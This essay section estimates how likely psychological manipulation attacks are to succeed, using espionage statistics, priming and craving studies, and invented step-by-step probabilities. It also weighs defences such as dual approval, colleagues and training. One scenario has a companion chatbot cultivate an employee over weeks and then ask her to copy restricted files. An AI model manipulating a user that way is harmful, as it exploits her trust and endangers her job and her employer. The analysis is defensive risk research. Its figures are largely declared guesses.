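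These figures don't show how much debt or divorce raises the risk, because there is no comparison group of loyal employees, many of whom are also in debt. More than four million Americans held security clearances in 2015, while the study found only 67 people who had begun spying since 1990, or fewer than three a year. Many spies are never caught, but spying is still so rare that even if debt made it ten times as likely, almost nobody in debt would become a spy.

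The CIA's *psychology of espionage* reports a survey in which employees ranked loneliness, anger and feeling unrecognised among the top vulnerabilities. The ranking reflects informed opinion rather than data on spies. Another CIA article describes a model in which espionage requires a vulnerable personality, a crisis and an opportunity. If that model is right, an attacker who causes a crisis has met only one of the three conditions.

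Outside control also seems to be rare. Coercion was a strong motive for 7% of the spies who began before 1980 and for none since. Of those who began after 1990, 60% volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited roughly a quarter, and friends or family recruited the rest. So hostile services did not select and cultivate most of these spies.

Some cases resemble scenario C. Benjamin Bishop, a 59-year-old military contractor, was working in Hawaii while his wife and daughter stayed in Utah. In 2011 he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference, and they became lovers. She asked for help with her research, and he gave her classified information. He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than seven years in prison. An attachment can lead someone to break serious rules, but one case isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

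### The three scenarios in numbers

Suppose an attacker has a 0.7 chance of finding the trigger, 0.7 of delivering the cue, 0.5 of changing the person's state, 0.2 of getting the desired behaviour and 0.2 of gaining from it. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0098

The attack succeeds about 1% of the time. If a better AI system made the first three steps certain, the figure would rise only to 4%, because the last two steps would be as hard as before.

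*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) models the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks with Bayesian networks, which represent how the chance of each event depends on other events. Nobody has the data to build such a network for the three scenarios, but published results can provide some of the probabilities.

The table below treats the change in state and the behaviour as one step, because most experiments measured what people did after a cue. Its figures include only the chance that the attack adds, since the reviewer might have approved the request anyway.

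| Step | A: friendly words | B: alcohol cues | C: chatbot's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the trigger | 1 (the words are generic) | 0.2 to 0.8 (guess) | 0.9 (guess) |
| Deliver the cue | 0.9 (guess) | 0.8 (guess) | 0.9 (guess) |
| Added chance of the behaviour | 0 to 0.08 (from published effects) | 0.0006 to 0.025 (from published effects) | 0.01 to 0.2 (guess) |
| Attacker gains | 0.5 (guess) | 0.2 (guess) | 0.5 (guess) |
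| Whole attack | 0 to 3.6% | 0.002% to 0.3% | 0.4% to 8% |

In scenario A, the low figure comes from the independent priming replications. The high figure is based on a meta-analysis, which deserves less weight, and on the assumption that the reviewer normally approves one request in ten. The true figure is probably close to zero.

The low figure for scenario B assumes an ordinary day and uses the craving odds ratio corrected for publication bias. The high figure assumes the attacker can identify the operator's riskiest days as well as researchers who survey patients four times a day, which is very unlikely. So although scenario B has the best-established trigger, it gives the attacker the least chance of control. The risk to the operator himself is much greater than 0.3%, because harming him doesn't require the last step.

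Scenario C has the highest range, but it also relies most on guesswork. The only related figure is the 46% who installed a harmless app, whereas the employee would be risking her job. Researchers could narrow the range by having volunteers talk to a companion chatbot for some weeks while doing paid work for a mock company, then having the chatbot ask them to break a company rule.

### One target or many

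An attack with a 1% chance of success is little use against one particular person, but across 100 independent targets it has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This matters to companies as well as fraud victims, because an attacker who wants a file may not care which employee copies it.

The targets' responses are not independent if they share a defence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company's filter blocks every message, and that otherwise each of the 100 people has a 2% chance of complying. The average chance per person is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 43%. Employees also warn each other, so one person's suspicion can protect the rest.

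The same reasoning applies to a patient attacker who keeps trying one person. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding and a chance r of exposing the attacker, which ends the attack. If those chances stay the same, then however long the attacker continues:

chance of succeeding before exposure = p / (p + r)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of exposing the attacker, an attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds half the time. If exposure is ten times as likely as success, the attacker succeeds only about 9% of the time. Persistence therefore helps the attacker when failed attempts go unnoticed, and ordinary protections work by making success rarer or exposure more likely.

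Requiring a second person's approval makes an attack less likely to succeed. If the second reviewer would approve one in ten of the requests that the first wrongly approved, p falls from 1% to 0.1%. With a 10% chance of exposure, the attacker's overall chance drops from 9% to about 1%. But if both reviewers rely on the same slanted report, the second might approve half of those requests, and the overall chance would be nearly 5%. The second reviewer should therefore have a separate source of information.

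Consulting colleagues before approving a request can help. In a 1966 experiment by Hofling and colleagues, an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. All but one were about to do it when the researchers stopped them. In 1977, Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and a chance to talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Rank and Jacobson made both changes at once, so either could explain the difference. The 1966 experiment also shows that a plausible order can be enough to obtain a dangerous act from people who are not upset.

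Relying on colleagues has limits. Tips and surveillance made up about three-fifths of the known means of detection in Herbig's study of spies, but three-quarters of those who began after 1990 had already passed on information by the time they were caught. People are also reluctant to report someone they work with.

Training may reduce the number of mistakes. The success rate of Tóth and colleagues' emails halved within six months after training became mandatory for employees who fell for one. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the emails changed from month to month, so the training may not explain the whole drop. Other protections can work even after someone has been fooled. In the trial with older people, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked on a phishing email had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

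Good treatment lowers the chance that the operator will drink on any given day, whether or not anyone is attacking him. His employer can help by letting him hand over a shift without penalty when he is struggling. If he could lose his job for admitting to a craving, he has a reason to hide it, and his colleagues can't step in if he does.

The employee in scenario C is the most exposed to a patient attacker. The chatbot can try a different approach every evening, she may forgive a request that fails, and nobody else sees the conversation. Her employer can't do much about these conversations, but it can limit which files she can copy, require a colleague's approval for the sensitive ones, and check unusual transfers.
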